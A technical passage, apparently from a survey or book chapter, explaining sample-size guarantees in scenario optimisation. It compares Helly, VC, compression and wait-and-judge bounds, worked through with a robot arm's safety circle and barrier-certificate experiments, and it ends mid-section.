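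Calafiore also derives a formula that needs no search by computer:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ζ − 1).

It gives 3,164 runs for the arm, well above the exact figure, but it shows clearly that the sample size grows in proportion to ζ and 1/ε, and only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

### Why every distribution gives the same formula

The proof relies on symmetry between the samples. It is easiest to follow if we first suppose that every sample set has exactly ζ support constraints.

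The first condition is that the optimum is unique. If several designs tie for the lowest cost, a fixed rule has to choose among them, for example by taking the one closest to the origin. The second condition is non-degeneracy, which means that solving the program with only the support constraints gives the same optimum as solving it with all N. This fails if one of the circle's defining positions appears twice in the record. Deleting either copy leaves the other, so neither counts as a support constraint, although the circle depends on that position. Such coincidences have probability zero when positions vary continuously, but a camera that rounds to the nearest centimetre does produce them. Calafiore explains that tiny random shifts of the constraints can remove them, provided the constraints always leave some room around the solution.

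Under these two conditions, exactly one group of ζ samples determines the optimum. There are C(N, ζ) groups of that size. Reordering i.i.d. samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so each group has probability 1/C(N, ζ) of determining the optimum.

Now take any one group, solve the program with those ζ samples alone, and call the risk of this provisional design v. The group determines the full optimum exactly when none of the other N−ζ samples violates the provisional design. The other samples are independent of the group and come from the distribution that defines the risk, so this has probability (1−v)^(N−ζ). Averaging over the possible values of v must give the probability found by symmetry:

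∫ (1−v)^(N−ζ) dF(v) = 1/C(N, ζ),

where F(v) is the probability that the provisional risk is at most v. The equation holds for every N from ζ upwards, and only one function F satisfies all of these equations at once, namely F(v) = v^ζ. The distribution of the samples has dropped out.

This is easier to understand with a single variable. Suppose the engineer centres the circle on the arm's base and chooses only the radius, so that ζ = 1. After one run, the circle passes through the recorded position, and its risk is the probability that the next run reaches further from the base. If the distance varies continuously, this risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An arm that usually stays close to its base gives a smaller circle than one that usually reaches far out, but the risk has the same distribution for both.

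The event "the risk exceeds ε" can now happen in C(N, ζ) mutually exclusive ways, one for each group, so

Pr[ risk > ε ] = C(N, ζ) ∫ (1−v)^(N−ζ) ζ v^(ζ−1) dv, integrated from v = ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial sum, one term at a time.

Some sample sets have fewer than ζ support constraints, as when two positions determine the circle. Calafiore gives each sample a random label and adds the remaining samples with the highest labels to the support constraints until the group has ζ members. A new sample then counts as an error if it violates the design or if its label is high enough to displace one of the added samples. The formula is exact for this inflated risk and an upper bound for the true risk, which is never larger.

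The bound is exact for fully supported problems, which Campi and Garatti (2008) define in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* as those with exactly n support constraints with probability one. Their example is the strip of smallest vertical width around 1,650 random points in the plane, which has three variables. For points drawn from any density, the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is about 10^-5. For the smallest disc around the same points, 10^-5 is only an upper limit, because two points are sometimes enough to determine the disc.

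Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019) point out in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* that the symmetry argument does not use convexity. Convexity gives the bound ζ ≤ n through Helly's theorem. In a non-convex program, all N samples may be support constraints.

### From 300 million runs to 1,905

The exact formula took a few years to find. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, began with the average risk, which a short argument controls. Draw N + 1 samples and solve the program with the first N. The last sample can violate the solution only if it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. At most n of the N + 1 samples are, and the last is no more likely to be one of them than any other. The average risk is therefore at most

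n/(N + 1).

Before the engineer starts a series of 1,905 runs, the chance that run 1,906 will end outside the painted circle is at most 3/1,906, or about 0.16%.

However, the average gives little information about the misleading sample sets. Calafiore and Campi combined it with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds ε with probability at most a/ε. The resulting sample size, n/(εδ) − 1, grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). For the arm, it is about 300 million runs.

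A year later, Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replaced this with a bound on the probability of a misleading sample set,

Pr[ risk > ε ] ≤ C(N, n)(1−ε)^(N−n).

One way to obtain it is to apply the union bound to the candidate designs, one for each group of n samples. A bad candidate is consistent with all the other N−n samples with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−n). The arm now needs 3,648 runs.

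The union bound is loose here, and for small ε the sum can be far above 1. For the disc around 1,650 points, Campi and Garatti calculate that the 2006 formula bounds a probability by 48.4, which is uninformative. They instead use the fact that exactly one group determines the optimum, and find the distribution of its risk. For ten variables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-5, this reduces the required sample size from 8,675 to 2,942.

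| Year | Bound | Runs for the arm (ε = 1%, δ = 10^-6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Average risk and Markov's inequality (Calafiore and Campi) | 299,999,999 |
| 2006 | Union bound over groups of samples (Calafiore and Campi) | 3,648 |
| 2008 | Binomial tail (Campi and Garatti) | 1,905 |

### Programs that may have no solution

Campi and Garatti's theorem assumes that the program has a solution for every possible sample set. The smallest circle meets this assumption, since a large enough circle contains any finite set of positions. Other designs may not meet it if, for example, the samples are random loads on a beam of limited thickness and no allowed beam could carry some set of loads.

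Helly's theorem gives a slightly weaker limit for an infeasible program. Some group of at most n + 1 constraints cannot all be satisfied at once. Removing a constraint outside that group leaves the program infeasible, so only constraints in that group can be support constraints. With infeasible cases allowed, ζ can therefore be n + 1.

Campi and Garatti stated without proof that their bound with n terms also limits the probability that a solution exists and has a risk above ε. Calafiore refutes this with an example that minimizes a single variable x. Each sample is a fair coin toss. Heads requires x to be at least 1, and tails requires it to lie between −2 and −1. With two samples, the program has no solution if the tosses differ, which happens half the time. Otherwise the solution is 1 or −2, and it violates the next toss's constraint with probability one half.

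The probability that a solution exists and has a risk above 40% is therefore 50%. Campi and Garatti's formula gives an upper bound of (1−0.4)², or 36%. With ζ = 2 the bound rises to 84%, which is consistent with the example. The example is degenerate because the coin produces identical constraints, but the degeneracy doesn't cause the failure. Adding a small random amount to each limit would remove the ties and still leave the risk at one half or more.

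For a three-variable program that may be infeasible, ζ ≤ 4, so the arm's ε and δ require 2,126 samples instead of 1,905. The conclusion is also weaker. With confidence 1−δ, either the program has no solution or its solution has a risk of at most ε.

### Discarding samples

A few extreme positions can make the smallest circle much larger than it would be without them. More generally, the optimal value of a design problem may depend heavily on very rare cases. Calafiore and Campi describe a problem of minimizing x when x must be at least a million in one case out of a million and at least zero in all others. The smallest x that covers every case is a million, while ignoring the rare case allows x to be zero with a risk of 10^-6. A scenario program with 1,905 samples will almost certainly miss the rare case and return zero. Its risk is far below 1%, but the guarantee limits only how often the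 design fails, not how badly.

The engineer can make this trade deliberately by discarding r of the N samples and solving the program with the rest. Calafiore proves that

Pr[ risk > ε ] ≤ C(r+ζ−1, r) B(N, ε, r+ζ−1),

provided that the final design violates every discarded constraint and that the rule for discarding doesn't depend on the order of the samples. The rest of the rule is up to the engineer. Campi and Garatti reached a similar result independently in *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization*.

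The binomial tail now includes up to r + ζ − 1 errors. The factor in front accounts for the choice of which samples to discard. Several circles may each leave out exactly r positions, and the rule selects one of them, but the proof adds up the probabilities for all of them. For the arm, the factor is (r+1)(r+2)/2. Discarding one position raises the required number of runs from 1,905 to 2,252, and discarding ten raises it to 4,349.

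Ten out of 4,349 is 0.23%, much less than the permitted risk of 1%, but the discarded share approaches 1% as the sample grows. Calafiore tabulates the case ζ = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^-9, which requires 3,134 samples if none are discarded. Discarding 50 requires 13,370 samples (0.37% discarded), and discarding 200 requires 34,974 (0.57%).

Calafiore illustrates the theorem with an enclosing circle like the arm's. The program generates 500 random points, 70% of them from a standard bell curve and the rest from a wider, horizontally stretched cloud. It leaves out 42 points and draws the smallest circle around the other 458, with a radius of 3.54. With ε = 0.2, the theorem limits the probability of a misleading sample to 5.26 × 10^-9, so the circle almost certainly contains at least 80% of the distribution. Discarding only 11 of the 500 points, or increasing the sample to 1,024, would raise this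 to 90% with similar confidence.

Which samples are discarded affects the size of the circle but not the guarantee. A greedy method repeatedly removes the sample whose removal reduces the objective most. For a circle, it only has to consider the two or three positions that currently determine the circle. The greedy choice isn't always the best, and trying every set of r samples quickly becomes impractical, but fast exact algorithms exist for circles.

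If the engineer finds the best set of samples to discard, Calafiore also shows how close the circle is to the smallest one possible. For example, if ζ = 3 and the engineer discards the best set of 478 from 6,385 samples, then with confidence 1−10^-6 the resulting circle has a risk of at most 10% and is no larger than the smallest circle with a risk of 6%. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution.

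The theorem applies when the engineer chooses r before seeing the data. To compare the circles for r = 0 to 10 and then pick one, the engineer can give each value of r an eleventh of δ, just as a tester divides δ among repeated tests.

### When fewer constraints can matter

The upper bound ζ ≤ n may be far too high for a program with many variables. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, notes that the Helly dimension is often hard to calculate, while an upper bound is usually much easier to find. Any upper bound can replace ζ in the theorem, so a tighter one reduces the required sample size.

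The engineer can reduce the number of runs by restricting the design. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) points out that ζ falls to 1 when the design can vary only along a single line, as with the circle centred on the arm's base. The engineer then needs only 1,375 runs, no more than for a circle fixed in advance. This saves 530 runs but may take up more floor space, because a circle centred on the base can't be smaller than the smallest circle overall.

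Some problems need fewer samples even without such a restriction. Suppose one program chooses circles for two robot arms and therefore has six variables. The positions of the first arm constrain only the three variables of its own circle, so at most three of those positions can be support constraints. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) formalises this idea. It defines the support rank of a family of constraints as n minus the number of dimensions in which the family leaves the design completely free. Each family then gets its own risk level and sample size. If a 5% risk is acceptable for the second arm because people rarely come near it, 374 runs are enough for its circle at δ = 10^-6, while the first arm still needs 1,905.

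The way the uncertainty enters the constraints can also lower ζ. Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2015), in *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence*, consider constraints of the form

H(x) + s ≤ 0,

where the random quantity s is a single number. Whatever design one chooses, the sample with the largest s gives the strictest constraint. Only that sample can be a support constraint, so ζ is at most 1 even if x has a thousand variables and all of them affect H.

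If u random quantities enter a single inequality linearly, with coefficients that depend on the design, ζ is at most u + 1. The samples interact with the design only through these u coefficients and one constant term, so the program behaves as if it had u + 1 variables. With q inequalities per sample, the bound is q(u + 1). If squares and products of the random quantities also appear, the bound becomes q(u(u+3)/2 + 1).

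For a controller with 50 variables and one inequality that depends linearly on four disturbances, this reduces the limit on ζ from 50 to 5. With the arm's ε and δ, Calafiore's explicit formula then requires 3,564 samples instead of 12,564. If the inequality also contains squares and products of the disturbances, the limit is 15. Zhang and colleagues recommend calculating both this limit and the support rank, then using the smaller.

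### Variables that must be whole numbers

Some design variables can take only whole values, such as the number of sensors or the row of floor tiles on which a circle is centred. The set of allowed designs is then no longer convex, but a version of Helly's theorem still holds. *Beyond Chance-Constrained Convex Mixed-Integer Optimization* (De Loera, La Haye and colleagues, 2015) uses this version to extend the scenario approach.

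Doignon proved that to tell whether convex sets in n dimensions share a point with whole-number coordinates, one must check groups of 2^n sets instead of n + 1. A square shows why groups of three are not enough in the plane. Take a square with sides of length 1 and corners at whole-number coordinates, and for each corner draw the triangle formed by the other three. Any three of these triangles share a corner of the square, but all four share only its centre, which doesn't have whole-number coordinates.

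With k whole-number variables and m continuous ones, the group size is 2^k(m + 1). By the same argument as before, at most 2^k(m + 1) − 1 sampled constraints are needed to rule out every better design. If the arm's circle must be centred on a corner between floor tiles but may have any radius, then k = 2 and m = 1, and the limit rises from three constraints to seven.

The exact binomial bound may no longer apply, because whole-number variables easily make a program degenerate. For example, two recorded positions might each be enough to rule out a neighbouring tile corner as the centre. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither is a support constraint, yet removing both could change the optimum. De Loera and colleagues therefore use the older union bound, which holds even when more than one group of constraints determines the optimum. Solving it for seven constraints gives 6,666 runs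 for the arm, while the same type of bound gives 3,648 for a freely placed centre. Their explicit formula gives 9,225.

The factor 2^k makes the method impractical when there are many whole-number variables. Suppose an engineer must decide whether to install each of twenty optional barriers. The Helly number can be as high as 2^20, and the explicit formula then requires about 968 million samples. But there are only 2^20 possible designs, so the engineer can instead use the bound for a finite list, which De Loera and colleagues cite from Luedtke and Ahmed. With the arm's ε and δ, this bound requires 2,768 samples.

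## Where the VC and Helly bounds differ

With ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, the arm needs 1,905 runs under the Helly bound and 20,042 under the VC bound of Alamo, Tempo and Camacho. The VC guarantee holds for any circle around the recorded positions, while the Helly guarantee holds only for the smallest such circle.

Suppose the smallest circle blocks a doorway. The Helly bound still holds if the engineer enlarges the circle around the same centre, because a circle that contains the smallest one has at most the same risk. If the engineer then slides the enlarged circle away from the door, it may still contain every recorded position, but the bound no longer applies once the circle leaves out some floor that the smallest circle covered. The bound also doesn't apply to a circle that a computer returns before reaching the optimum.

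An engineer who chooses the optimisation rules in advance can use fewer runs. A lemma in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* covers several rules at once by dividing δ among them. Suppose ten rules each minimise the radius plus a small penalty that pushes the centre towards a different part of the room. With δ = 10^-7 for each rule, 2,158 runs are enough, and the engineer can compare all ten circles before choosing one.

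### A convex program with infinite VC dimension

A scenario program can have a guarantee even if its VC dimension is infinite. Berger and Jungers (2025) prove this in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* with a convex program in two variables. The design is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the objective is to move it as far right as possible.

For any number k, the construction assigns each subset of {1, …, k} its own point on the upper-right quarter of the disc's boundary. Constraint i allows the polygon whose corners are the top of the disc and the points of all subsets that contain i. A polygon with its corners on a circle touches the circle only at those corners, so each subset's point satisfies exactly the constraints numbered in that subset. The designs therefore shatter the k constraints, however large k is. Further constraints of the form "stay above height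 y" can make any of these points the optimum, so the VC dimension is infinite even if one counts only the designs that the program can return.

The top of the disc satisfies every constraint, so the program always has a solution. The program has two variables, so at most two samples determine the optimum. The union bound over pairs of samples, which also holds for degenerate programs, gives 2,894 samples for ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6.

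In the same program, points other than the optimum can satisfy every sampled constraint and still have a much higher risk. Suppose k is one million, the million polygon constraints are equally likely, and we draw 2,894 of them. The point assigned to the set of numbers drawn satisfies every sampled constraint and violates all the others, so its risk is at least 99.7%. The optimum under the same samples has a risk of at most 1%, with confidence 1−10^-6. No VC bound could guarantee a 1% risk here, because it would have to cover both points.

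### A non-convex program in which every sample counts

*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* contains an example with the opposite properties. A design is a point in space, at height z and at distance r from a vertical axis in the direction θ. The program looks for the lowest point that satisfies

z ≥ −r and z ≥ r cos(θ − s_i) − 1 for i = 1, …, N.

Each sample s_i is an angle, and its constraint keeps the design above a tilted plane, which is a convex condition. Only the fixed condition z ≥ −r, which keeps the design above a downward-opening cone, is non-convex.

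Each plane rises in the direction of its own angle, so the lowest allowed point lies in the middle of the widest gap between neighbouring angles. If N angles are evenly spaced, with N at least 5, the lowest height is −1/(1 + cos(π/N)). Removing any angle merges two gaps and lowers this height to −1/(1 + cos(2π/N)), so every sample is a support constraint. With five samples, the height drops from −0.553 to −0.764. If the angles are uniformly random, nearly even spacing has a positive probability for every N, so ζ is infinite and the binomial bound gives no sample size.

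The optimum is still a good design, because a new angle violates it only if it falls in the widest gap, which shrinks as samples accumulate. For uniform angles, the probability that some gap exceeds 1% of the circle is at most N × 0.99^(N−1), so 2,139 samples are enough for δ = 10^-6. The VC bound also applies, because the angles that violate any given design form an arc, and arcs of a circle have d = 3. This bound requires 20,042 samples, the same number as for the arm.

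The paper's fix applies to programs like this one, where the sampled constraints are convex but the cost or a fixed condition is not. The engineer chooses M linear objectives before sampling, then solves M convex programs, one for each objective, with the same N samples. The engineer then looks for the best design only within the convex hull of the M optima, the smallest convex set containing them.

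By a theorem of Carathéodory, every point of the hull is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the optima, where n is the number of variables. If a new sample's constraint rules out the average, it must also rule out at least one of those optima, because the constraint is convex. The risk of any design in the hull is therefore at most the sum of n + 1 risks. Allowing each optimum a risk of ε/(n+1) and a share δ/M of the probability of being misled leads to the sufficient sample size

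N ≥ 1.582 × ((n+1)/ε) × (ζ − 1 + ln(M/δ)),

where ζ now refers to the M convex programs, 1.582 is e/(e−1), and M is at least n + 1.

With three variables and a hundred objectives, this gives 12,923 samples at the arm's ε and δ. Ten thousand objectives, which trace the feasible set more finely, raise the number to 15,837. If each program searches only along a fixed line, ζ is 1 and a hundred objectives need 11,657 samples. The guarantee covers the whole hull, so it still holds if the solver finds only a local optimum, which is often all it can find in a non-convex problem. However, the hull may leave out the best design, whereas a VC bound, if d is finite, covers every design that satisfies the samples.

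The repair also works for discrete choices. If the engineer can combine the continuous variables with any of L alternatives, ln(M/δ) becomes ln(LM/δ). Twenty optional barriers give L = 2^20, which raises the requirement for a hundred objectives from 12,923 to 21,695 samples. The amount of computation can grow much more, since it may be necessary to solve 105 million convex programs.

### Calafiore's comparison

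Calafiore compares the two theories for programs that discard a share ρ of their samples. The question is how likely the true risk is to exceed ρ by more than ε. For large N, the main factor in each bound is

exp(−Nε²/(4(ρ+ε))) in the VC bound and exp(−Nε²/(2(ρ+ε))) in the scenario bound.

Each bound also contains a power of N. If every sampled constraint is a half-space in n dimensions, the VC dimension d is n + 1, and the exponent of N is n + 1 in the VC bound and n − 1 in the scenario bound.

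Calafiore concludes that the VC bound is exponentially worse as N increases. This refers to the ratio of the two probabilities at a given N. For a given δ, the ratio of the required sample sizes stays moderate and approaches two as δ shrinks. With n = 3, ρ = ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, the VC formula gives about 47,600 samples and the scenario formula about 9,900. Calafiore's more practical objection is that the VC bound requires an upper limit on d, which is generally difficult to find, while convexity immediately gives a limit on ζ.

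### One certificate with two guarantees

Wu and colleagues derive both kinds of bound for the same barrier function h, a weighted sum of m fixed terms. They know how the system moves under a given disturbance, but not how the disturbances are distributed. The function must not be positive outside the safe set, and from every state x in the safe set, each sampled disturbance must lead to a state x′ with

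h(x′) ≥ γh(x),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The certified region consists of the states where h is positive. If a disturbance satisfies the condition, it takes every state in the region to another state in the region.

Their VC and scenario sample sizes are

(5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)) and (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

A fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has 15 terms, so m = 15 and d is at most 15. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the VC bound requires about 66,352 disturbance samples and the Helly bound about 4,382. For a non-degenerate program, using the exact binomial tail would reduce the Helly figure to 2,978.

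The scenario bound gives the stronger guarantee here, even though it requires fewer samples. The VC argument classifies disturbances by whether they break the barrier condition at one fixed state, so its δ of 0.1% applies to each state separately. If a thousand states each had their own 0.1% of misleading sample sets, with no overlap, every possible sample set would be misleading about one of them. Wu and colleagues call this per-state guarantee state-pointwise. They warn that several earlier papers take a bound that holds for one fixed choice and apply it to a choice that depends on the data, a step that needs its own justification.

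The scenario argument combines all the states into one constraint per disturbance by requiring the largest value of γh(x) − h(x′) over all states x in the safe set to be at most zero. Each difference is linear in the m weights, and the largest of any number of linear functions is convex. The program therefore still has m variables and one convex constraint per sample, however many states there are. With confidence 1−δ, a new disturbance breaks the condition somewhere in the safe set with probability at most ε. Applying VC theory to the combined constraint would require a new bound on its VC dimension, which convexity alone does not provide, as Berger and Jungers's example shows.

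An engineer can also cover all states with a grid. Dividing δ among a million grid points raises the VC requirement only from about 66,352 to 73,260 samples, but the engineer must also know how quickly the barrier condition can change between grid points. Wu and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

The companion paper, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, drops the assumption that the system's motion is known and samples states and disturbances together. Its guarantee covers most states rather than all. With 14 coefficients and one slack variable, the same 4,382 samples are enough to guarantee that at least 90% of states have at most a 10% probability of leaving the safe set at the next step. The VC version again needs about 66,352 samples, but it also allows functions that are not linear in their coefficients, including some neural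 networks.

### Several steps

A guarantee for every state in the region extends to a whole trajectory. With probability at least 1−ε, the next disturbance keeps the system in the region from any state in it, so it does not matter where the previous step ended. If future disturbances are independent and come from the distribution that produced the samples, the probabilities multiply:

Pr[ the system stays in the region for k steps ] ≥ (1−ε)^k.

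The engineer counts δ only once, because a sample set that is not misleading supports all k steps. The engineer can't chain a pointwise guarantee this way, because after one step the system is in a new random state, and the samples may be misleading about that state. A guarantee for 90% of states has a similar weakness, since the first step may lead into the remaining 10%.

With ε = 1%, the guaranteed probability of staying in the region is 95.1% over five steps but only 36.6% over a hundred. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a thousand steps in 100 seconds. To guarantee a 99% probability over a thousand steps, ε has to be about 0.001%, and the scenario formula with m = 15 then requires about 4.36 million samples.

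### What the experiments certified

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated systems with δ = 0.001, using the smallest sample size the scenario formula allows. They compared it with a robust method that requires the barrier condition to hold for every possible disturbance, and so can only be used if the exact range of disturbances is known.

In the first example, a system with two variables, the sampled method used a fourth-degree polynomial to certify a region covering 64.5% of the safe set at ε = 1%. The robust method found no region with polynomials of degree four or six, but with degree eight it found one covering 45.4%. Relaxing ε to 50% enlarged the sampled method's region to 85.8% and cut the computing time from 463 seconds to 3.5.

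At ε = 20%, raising the polynomial degree from four to eight reduced the certified share from 73.9% to 70.3%. A higher degree means more coefficients, which require more samples, and every sample is another disturbance that the region has to withstand. An unnecessarily large sample size can therefore reduce the certified area and increase computing time. In a predator–prey model at ε = 10%, however, raising the degree from four to six increased the certified share of the safe set from zero to 72.7%.

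For a model of a jet engine, the method certified no region, even with ε as high as 99%. It also certified none for two other examples at ε = 10%. The program always has a feasible solution, because setting every weight to zero satisfies all its constraints. The barrier function is then zero everywhere and the certified region is empty. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to no state. Neither sample-size formula predicts whether a useful region exists.

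Wu and colleagues attribute such failures partly to requiring the region to withstand every sampled disturbance, however rare. Their alternative limits only the average value of a barrier function after one step. For the jet engine, its lower bound on the probability of staying safe for one step averaged about 52% over the safe set. Knowing the true distribution would have raised this average by only one percentage point. However, the alternative needs far more samples. With the jet engine settings, its formula requires about 294 million sampled disturbances, even if the vector of polynomial terms never has a length above 1. The guarantee is again pointwise and covers a single step.

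### What confidence and rare risks cost

The table gives the number of samples needed when no errors are allowed among them. The Helly column uses the exact binomial tail, and the VC column uses the formula of Alamo, Tempo and Camacho. "Complexity" is ζ in the Helly column and d in the VC column.

| ε | δ | Complexity | Region fixed in advance | Optimum of a convex program (Helly) | Any region that fits (VC) |
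|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^-3 | 3 | 688 | 1,119 | 16,589 |
| 1% | 10^-6 | 3 | 1,375 | 1,905 | 20,042 |
| 1% | 10^-9 | 3 | 2,062 | 2,655 | 23,496 |
| 1% | 10^-6 | 15 | 1,375 | 4,089 | 69,807 |
| 0.1% | 10^-6 | 3 | 13,809 | 19,121 | 234,959 |
| 0.0001% | 10^-6 | 3 | 13.8 million | 19.1 million | 338.6 million |

Reducing δ from 10^-6 to 10^-9 adds 750 runs for the smallest circle and 3,454 for an arbitrary one. Because lowering δ requires relatively few extra runs, Calafiore suggests values such as 10^-9, at which an engineer can in practice ignore the chance of a misleading sample set.

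Reducing ε, by contrast, increases the number of samples at least in proportion. A tenfold reduction multiplies the Helly figure by ten, and the VC figure by almost twelve because of its extra logarithm. Calafiore's table for ζ = 5 and δ = 10^-9 shows the same pattern, with 301 samples for ε = 10% and 31,459 for ε = 0.1%. An error that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear until the number of runs approaches a million.

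If each run of the arm takes a minute, certifying a risk of one in a million takes 26 years of continuous operation for a circle fixed in advance, 36 years for the smallest circle and 644 years for an arbitrary one. Accepting less confidence doesn't make this practical, since even with δ = 10% the fixed circle needs 2.3 million clean runs, or more than four years. For a risk of one in a billion, all these durations are at least a thousand times as long.

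Simulated runs are much faster. At the speed of Blohm's cart-and-pole simulation, 19.1 million runs would take about four days. The guarantee would then apply to the simulator's distribution, which may differ from the real machine's.

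## Complexity measured after training: compression and support samples

The Helly bound depends on the largest number of samples that could determine the optimum, but the actual optimum often depends on far fewer. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) use a robot-navigation problem with 118 design variables as a benchmark. Based on the number of variables alone, 500 samples with δ = 10^-6 give a risk bound of about 33%, and a 4% bound would take about 4,400 samples. After solving the program, they found that a single sample determined the solution, which lowers the risk bound to 4.03% with the same 500 samples.

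### Compression

A learning method has the compression property if it can learn the same region from a few of the samples as from all of them. The smallest circle containing the sampled positions can be reproduced from two or three of them on its edge, and a support vector machine can be reproduced from its support vectors. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, traces the idea to an unpublished 1986 manuscript by Littlestone and Warmuth.

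The union bound over groups of samples, which gives Calafiore and Campi's formula of 2006, needs neither convexity nor optimisation. It also covers any method that always compresses to k samples and makes no errors on the data. The learned region is then one of C(N, k) candidates, one for each group of k samples, and the other N−k samples serve as its test. The probability that its risk exceeds ε is therefore at most

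C(N, k)(1−ε)^(N−k).

The number of samples needed to reproduce the region may vary from one data set to the next. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore let the risk level depend on k. If they give each k from 0 to N−1 an equal share of δ, the risk level for k samples is

ε(k) = 1 − (δ / (N C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

With confidence 1−δ, a region that compresses to s samples has risk at most ε(s). For the arm, with 1,905 runs and δ = 10^-6, the bound is 1.86% if two positions determine the circle and 2.20% if three do. The rule that memorises its N points has s = N, so its bound is 100%, which is also its true risk.

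The bound also applies outside engineering. For example, one insect of each species is enough to reproduce a list of the species caught so far. If 1,000 random catches include 11 species, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is at most 7.69%, again with δ = 10^-6.

### Wait and judge

Campi and Garatti published a sharper bound in 2018 under the name "wait-and-judge". The engineer solves the program first, counts the support samples s (those whose removal would change the solution), and only then calculates the risk bound. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, restate it as ε(s) = 1 − t, where t is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

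(δ/N) Σ C(m, s) t^(m−s) = C(N, s) t^(N−s), summed over m = s, …, N−1.

The sum on the left comes from a comparison with smaller programs. Let v be the risk of the solution to a program with k samples, all of them support samples. If we add m−k samples, this remains the solution exactly when it satisfies all of them, which has probability (1−v)^(m−k). In a non-degenerate program, exactly one group of support samples determines the solution. Averaging C(m, k)(1−v)^(m−k) over the possible groups therefore gives the probability that a program with m samples has k support samples. For every m, these probabilities sum to 1 over all k.

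For N samples, we need to bound the part of this total that comes from solutions with a risk above ε(k). The equation sets ε(k) so that, at any risk above it, each term for N samples is at most δ/N times the sum of the matching terms for the smaller programs, which have 0 to N−1 samples. Each of these N smaller programs has a total probability of 1, so the part above ε(k) is at most (δ/N) × N = δ.

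In practice, the equation reduces almost exactly to

Nε × C(N, s) ε^s (1−ε)^(N−s) = δ.

The factor after Nε is the probability that a region fixed in advance, with risk ε, has exactly s errors in N runs. The table gives the results for the arm with 1,905 runs and δ = 10^-6.

| Risk bound for the circle | Rests on two positions | Rests on three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Union over subsets | 1.86% | 2.20% |
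| Wait-and-judge | 1.17% | 1.30% |
| Helly bound, known in advance | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The wait-and-judge bound doesn't help here because it allows for every possible number of support samples, while the Helly bound uses the fact that a circle never has more than three. To reach 1% with the wait-and-judge bound, the engineer needs 2,235 runs if the circle turns out to have two support samples and 2,477 if it has three.

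Counting the support samples after training gives a tighter bound when the actual count is far below the limit known in advance. A program with 15 variables needs 4,089 samples for a Helly bound of 1%. If its solution turns out to depend on only three of those samples, the wait-and-judge bound is 0.61%.

### Why the risk lies near s/N

A position is a support sample exactly when the smallest circle around the other N−1 positions does not contain it. The engineer could remove each run in turn and check whether the smallest circle around the remaining positions contains the removed one. The fraction of runs that fail this check is s/N, so this error rate is a natural estimate of the risk.

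Garatti and Campi, in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization*, prove that the risk is close to this estimate. They compare the program with both smaller programs and larger ones, of N+1 to 4N samples, and assign half of δ to each group. The resulting equation has two solutions, which give lower and upper bounds on the risk.

If 100 of 1,000 samples are support samples and δ = 10^-6, the risk lies between about 5.4% and 16.3%. With 10,000 of 100,000, the interval shrinks to between 9.4% and 10.6%. For the arm's circle, with two or three support positions, the lower limit is zero.

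Garatti and Campi later showed in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* that the width of the interval shrinks at least as fast as ln(N)/√N, up to a constant factor, for every value of s. The bound from the union over subsets does not converge to s/N in this way. If a tenth of the samples are support samples, that bound stays above 30% however many samples the engineer collects.

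The two-sided result holds for every distribution, provided that the samples are i.i.d., the program has a solution for every sample set, a fixed rule breaks ties, and the program is non-degenerate.

### Decisions that are not convex

Non-degeneracy is a mild condition for convex programs with continuously varying samples, but it usually fails for non-convex programs. For example, it can fail for the circle centred on a tile corner when two positions are interchangeable, because neither then counts as a support sample.

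Garatti and Campi's 2024 paper handles this by redefining s as the size of the smallest group of samples that reproduces the decision, rather than the number of support samples. They prove that the upper bound from the wait-and-judge equation still holds with this s, even in degenerate problems, but the lower bound no longer holds.

Their theorem requires that the method's decision not depend on the order of the samples, that it stay the same when samples it already satisfies are added, and that it change when a sample it violates is added. An exact optimiser with a fixed tie-breaking rule meets all three conditions. A local solver may not, because adding a sample that its decision already satisfies can alter its search and lead to a different decision. The older bound of Campi and colleagues needs only a decision that satisfies every sample and a smaller group of those samples from which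 the same procedure returns the same decision, so it also covers a solver that stops before reaching the optimum.

Finding the smallest group of samples that gives the same decision can take a very long search. A greedy method removes one sample at a time, solves the problem again, and leaves the sample out if the decision stays the same. This means solving the problem about N more times, and the final group may be larger than necessary, but the bound still holds for it.

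Campi and colleagues tested this on a control problem. The controller had to bring a system whose response is partly random close to a target in eight steps, using only whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. They drew 1,000 random versions of the system and chose the inputs that minimized the largest final deviation. The worst-case limit was 511 determining samples out of 1,000, which they considered too large for any meaningful conclusion. The greedy search found only three, which gave a risk bound of 3.9% with δ = 10^-6. The wait-and-judge equation lowers this bound to about 2.5%. In 100 repetitions with new samples, the search always found between three and seven determining samples, and the true risk never exceeded the bound.

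### Berger's bound

Berger considers methods that always compress to at most d samples and proves, without assuming non-degeneracy, that

Pr[ risk > ε ] ≤ C(N, d)(1−ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d) for every m from d to N.

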